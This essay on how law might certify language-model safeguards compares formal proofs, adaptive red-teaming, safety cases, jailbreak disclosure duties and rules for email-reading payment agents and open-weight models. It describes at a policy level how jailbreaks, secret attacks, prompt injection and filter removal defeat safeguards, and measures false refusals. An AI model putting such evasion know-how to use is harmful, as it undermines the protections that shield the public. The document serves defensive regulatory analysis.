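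The claim about irreversible harm is true of some misuse. Someone who uses a jailbreak to help make a pathogen must still obtain materials and do laboratory work, perhaps for months, and the developer may fix the jailbreak in the meantime. A cyberattack can take effect within hours, which leaves much less time for a fix. Proof needs an exact specification, and the least reversible harms tend to be the hardest to specify. Software can enforce an exact rule about payments, and a bank can sometimes reverse a bad payment. But nobody has an exact rule for identifying text that would help to cause an epidemic, which can't be reversed.

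### From weak tests to mandatory certificates

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that testing leaves a risk. To conclude that the law should require a certificate, one must also assume that it would remove much of that risk. For current chatbots it wouldn't, since the GPT-4o detector's certificate covers changes to about two tokens. No chatbot could be released if the law demanded proof against every possible prompt. If developers could choose the perturbation set instead, almost all chatbots could still be released, and attackers would keep using stories and translations.

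Some people would accept a halt. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence should be illegal unless it comes with provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling drugs without them. But drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, which are tests on a sample of patients. The comparison is a good argument for a legal threshold and for making the seller show that the product meets it. It isn't an argument for proof. (Drug trials also have an advantage over red-teaming, because patients don't search for ways to make the drug fail.)

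Developers allowed to choose what to certify would probably choose whatever was easiest. A filter that ignores most of the message can have an infinite certified radius, and Windows 2000 was certified under the assumption that its users were not hostile. A regulator could prevent this by writing the specification itself. But for a chatbot, the regulator would have to decide which rewordings of a harmful request the proof must cover, and no one knows how to describe that set.

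A certificate can also do harm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A company that trusts its certificate may not bother with other protections. Attackers can also use the certificate to decide where not to search, because no change within the certified region can alter the verdict. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used this information to build better attacks and concluded that publishing certificates can reduce security.

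Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to see them, which makes public checking harder. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the theorem, its assumptions and the overall certified share, but not the radius for each message. Their warnings mostly concern classifiers with a small perturbation set. A proof that no email can make an agent pay a stranger doesn't have that weakness, because it covers every email.

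### Guaranteed safety and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues have something more ambitious in mind than certifying a filter. Their *guaranteed safe AI* has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

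They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, automated red-teaming that responds to the system's answers is at level 4, and a limit on the failure probability that is certain to hold, given the world model, is at level 9. Only levels 8 and above count as strong guarantees, so on this scale nearly all the evidence about jailbreaks is far too weak to provide one.

They acknowledge that a chatbot that never gives "harmful" advice would be hard to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world. A measure that is easier to specify might match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimised for it.

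The world model can be wrong too. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability of completing a task without an error falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Even a flawless proof can therefore provide only a weak guarantee for a long task.

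In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that such guarantees are out of reach for most of the threats people worry about. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars ruled out certain internal bugs but didn't guarantee a landing, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson writes that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. People who use a chatbot over the internet also can't tell whether the proof they receive describes the system answering them.

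Some of this criticism applies to a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. As one reader of the essay pointed out, their example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that proof doesn't need a simulated body. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Omohundro also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have since passed that level, so writing proofs is much less of an obstacle than it was. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with the proofs. Writing the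 model and the specification is harder.

Another commenter gave a good example of why. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is far harder to prove that it never sends an ordinary-looking series of messages that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that proof would need a description of everything that can go wrong elsewhere. Dangerous advice from a chatbot poses the same problem, since the harm happens outside the system.

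Proof therefore has a narrower use than its advocates hope. A company can prove its synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list, but it can't prove the list contains every dangerous sequence. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only for tasks they could verify. Anyone who wants proof to be a general condition of release needs to answer that question. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes AI that writes verified software but thinks limiting AI to such uses would be uncompetitive.

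### The case for testing

The opposite argument begins with what attackers can afford:

1. Real attackers have limited time, money and skill.
2. Testers with at least the same resources can measure how hard the safeguards are to break.
3. A regulator can raise the required effort as attacks improve.
4. Safeguards are therefore good enough if breaking them takes more than the relevant attackers can or will spend.

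Automation weakens the claim about limited resources, because a novice can run software that applies an expert's method. If a jailbreak costs $100,000 to find today and the price halves every six months, it will cost $12,500 after 18 months. Defenders of testing can answer that testers should use the same software and that passing results should expire. This answer works as long as the testers' tools keep up with the attackers'. Defenders also have to compare the time and money a jailbreak takes with what the attacker would spend on the whole project, because ten hours of jailbreaking would hardly delay somebody who plans to spend a year on a weapon.

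Developers can make a test less informative by tuning their safeguards to it. In tests by Timm and colleagues, an expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many on the newer model as on the older one, or more. A regulator who tested only biology would have reported a large improvement, though these results don't show that the developer tuned the model to a test.

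Adaptive testing makes it harder to tune a model to the test because the attacks aren't fixed in advance. A developer could still learn the habits of a team that attacks every release, so regulators should rotate the teams. As a further precaution, the hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe doesn't train directly on the red team's inputs, except through the routine patching it applies to everyone's inputs.

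Secret attacks are a more serious problem. If a criminal finds a jailbreak and tells nobody, independent testers may not find it. An intelligence agency may have methods that no outside tester has. A proof would cover secret attacks, but only those inside its perturbation set. A standard based on testing should therefore state which attackers it excludes and require developers to pay for information about the rest. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market once the price drops to what a novice might pay.

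Attackers can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the whole industry's safety depends heavily on the capable model with the weakest safeguards. Holding two companies to a strict threshold does little good if attackers can buy the same help from a third. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI systems, which would put some pressure on the lowest-ranked developers.

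A regulator can raise the threshold only for models that developers can still change, so an open-weight model is held to the threshold in force on the day it is released.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* can combine tests and proofs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A developer can make an *inability* case, arguing that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, or a *control* case, arguing that its safeguards keep the risk low.

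AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains why test results alone aren't enough for a decision. A developer may know that a jailbreak takes seven hours without knowing whether seven hours is enough. In the safety case that AISI wrote with Clymer and colleagues, each red-teamer's work produces a curve showing how many harmful requests they can get answered for a given amount of time. The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

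$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a success, $f(t)$ the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ their chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards change $p$. If an attacker needs $r$ answers and can use $Q$ of them a day, the work takes $r/Q$ days without safeguards and

$$\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)$$

days with them, where $E(r)$ is the time spent on evasion. The risk that the model adds is the difference between this estimate and the same estimate for a world without the model.

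Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and gets five a day, so the work takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds another 40. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards cut the number who finish by 80%. If somebody then shares a jailbreak that takes a day to apply, the total drops to 21 days and nearly all the benefit disappears.

For that reason, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing after release and has one month to respond when the estimated risk approaches the limit. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. They chose the simulation's inputs for illustration. They also say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few answers or happen quickly.

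The result depends on many claims, including that the red-teamers are more competent than the attackers and that the test requests represent what attackers want. If a safety case relied on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards can also overstate how well they work together. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent, but an attacker looks for inputs that fool both.

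Still, a reviewer can see each claim and challenge the weakest one, which a success rate alone doesn't allow. A proof about an agent's payments could also support one branch of the argument, and red-teaming another.

Developers would normally write their own safety cases, and some write vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for quantifying its risk thresholds. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 proposal from the research organisation GovAI, addresses this problem for biological misuse. It calls for shared benchmarks, standard reports of how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and false-refusal rates on harmless prompts. Developers would report separately on each major way of offering the model, because one service may filter answers that another lets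 through. The requirements would become stricter as the model became more helpful in biology, and vetted researchers could get fuller access with extra oversight.

GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine several results into one rating for a given kind of attacker. A single rating would be convenient for regulators, but averaging the results could hide a serious weakness. The lowest result should set the rating, because an attacker will look for the weakest safeguard.

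### A duty to accept reports

None of this works well if people who find jailbreaks can't report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only from accepted participants who sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks, set up after the Fable 5 dispute, has none of these restrictions. Anyone can submit a report and tell other affected companies, and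 can publish once the timing is agreed.

Google objects that programmes of this kind don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing a jailbreak takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, that doesn't justify refusing reports of jailbreaks.

Developers may have a legal reason to stay silent, since a record of a known weakness could help someone sue them for negligence. A legal duty to accept and answer reports would reduce this incentive, because ignoring a report would break the law. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that grades reports, warns every affected developer at once, and allows publication after a limited delay. Software security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. The clearinghouse would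 need strong security, because its store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves.

### A combined requirement

Chip designers already prove small parts of a design correct and test the whole with random inputs. A requirement for language models could combine proof and testing in a similar way.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Proof | For every rule that people can write exactly, a computer-checked proof that covers all untrusted input |
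| Attack cost | No universal jailbreak in 1,200 hours of adaptive attacks by at least three independent teams |
| False refusals | At most 1% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Expiry | Six months after the tests |
| Retest | Within 30 days of a major change, a confirmed universal jailbreak or a new class of attack |
| Reports | Reply within two days, reproduce the attack within seven, and repair or restrict the model within 30, or within three if the harm could happen quickly |

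The developer would have to pass every part, so a proof about payments couldn't make up for weak safeguards on biology. An independent reviewer would compare the theorem with the rule and with the running software. The red-teamers would know the full design and use current automated attacks. They would also attack the code around the proof, where researchers have found most of the bugs in verified systems. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got useful answers to more than half of the requests on a private list.

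The 1,200 hours come from a version of the rule of three. If experts find a universal jailbreak once every $\mu$ hours on average, at a steady rate, the chance that they find none in $H$ hours is

$$e^{-H/\mu}.$$

This is below 5% when $\mu$ is less than about $H/3$, so 1,200 hours without success would support a claim that finding a jailbreak takes at least 400 hours on average. At $200 an hour, the test would cost $240,000 and support a claim that finding a jailbreak costs at least $80,000 in labour on average. Even with an average of 400 hours, an attacker would have a 10% chance of success within 42 hours. The rate isn't really steady, because people learn as they go and members of one team share ideas, which is the reason for using several teams.

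To show with 95% confidence that a model refuses fewer than 1% of harmless requests, testers could send it 1,000 such requests, using the same settings as in the attack test, and accept no more than four refusals. Scale AI, which built a benchmark that measures both false refusals and resistance to attacks, notes that other benchmark developers often test the two separately.

### A tool-using assistant

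For an assistant that reads a small company's email and pays its bills, two rules can be stated exactly. No text from an email, file or web page may cause a payment to a new account without the owner's approval, and no private data may go to anyone who lacks permission to read it. CaMeL and FIDES enforce rules of this kind without relying on the model to follow them. Red-teamers would test everything else, including whether the owner can get prohibited help from the assistant.

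A proof has a practical advantage over a test here, because the owner may install a new tool every week and nobody can run a 1,200-hour test each time. A proof can cover all tools that follow a fixed interface, provided that the software treats unlabelled data as untrusted. FIDES currently treats it as trusted, so the requirement would have to make untrusted the default.

The 1% cap on false refusals is a problem whether or not blocked tasks count as refusals. In Garby and colleagues' tests, policy checks stopped CaMeL from completing many ordinary banking tasks, so it would far exceed the cap if those tasks counted. If they didn't, a developer could pass with an assistant that hardly works. A separate minimum for completed tasks would be better, perhaps 80% of what the same assistant completes without the checks.

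The software could block fewer payments by asking for approval more often. But suppose the owner approves 5% of fraudulent payments, and an attacker sends 20 fake bills that each lead to a request. If the mistakes are independent, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting paid at least once. The proof would still hold, because the owner approved the payment. Testers should therefore include real users in their tests and measure how often those users approve fraudulent payments.

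Responsibility is also harder to assign than with one company and one chatbot. One firm may supply the model, another the software that enforces the rules, and a third the tools. The certificate should belong to the firm that combines them, which will often be the smallest and the least able to pay for tests.

### An open-weight model

Exact rules can still protect an agent built on an open-weight model, since the proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model. But the guarantee holds only where the surrounding software is running, and an attacker can download the model and run it without that software.

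The attack-cost test has to let red-teamers remove filters and retrain open-weight models. This often takes little effort, so few capable open-weight models would last close to 1,200 hours. Some developers hope to prevent retraining by *weight locking*, which makes a model's weights resist such changes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that informed attackers recovered some of the locked capabilities by rewriting the model's parameters in another form, and recommends using weight locking only as an additional safeguard.

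Expiry dates and repairs don't affect copies that people already have, so the safeguards would need a much larger margin at release. If the cost of an attack halves every year and the model stays useful for four years, safeguards must cost $1.28 million to break at release to still cost $80,000 at the end. The cap on false refusals would matter little, because users can remove the refusals as well. The developer could still accept reports, warn the companies that host the model and improve the next version.

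For a dangerous open-weight model, the combined requirement applies to one decision, whether to release it. Before release, the developer would have to make an inability case, showing that the model gives little dangerous help even after experts have stripped out its safeguards. CFG's *Beyond the binary* takes a similar position, proposing tiers of access and open release only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

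This would keep some useful models closed, and the result would depend on which other models testers used for comparison, as with the jailbreak severity scale. Leaving reckless releases out of the comparison could force a developer to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. Including them gives a better estimate of the added risk, but it rewards developers for waiting until someone else releases a dangerous model. A regulator could slow the resulting decline in standards, but not stop it, by updating the comparison only once a year.
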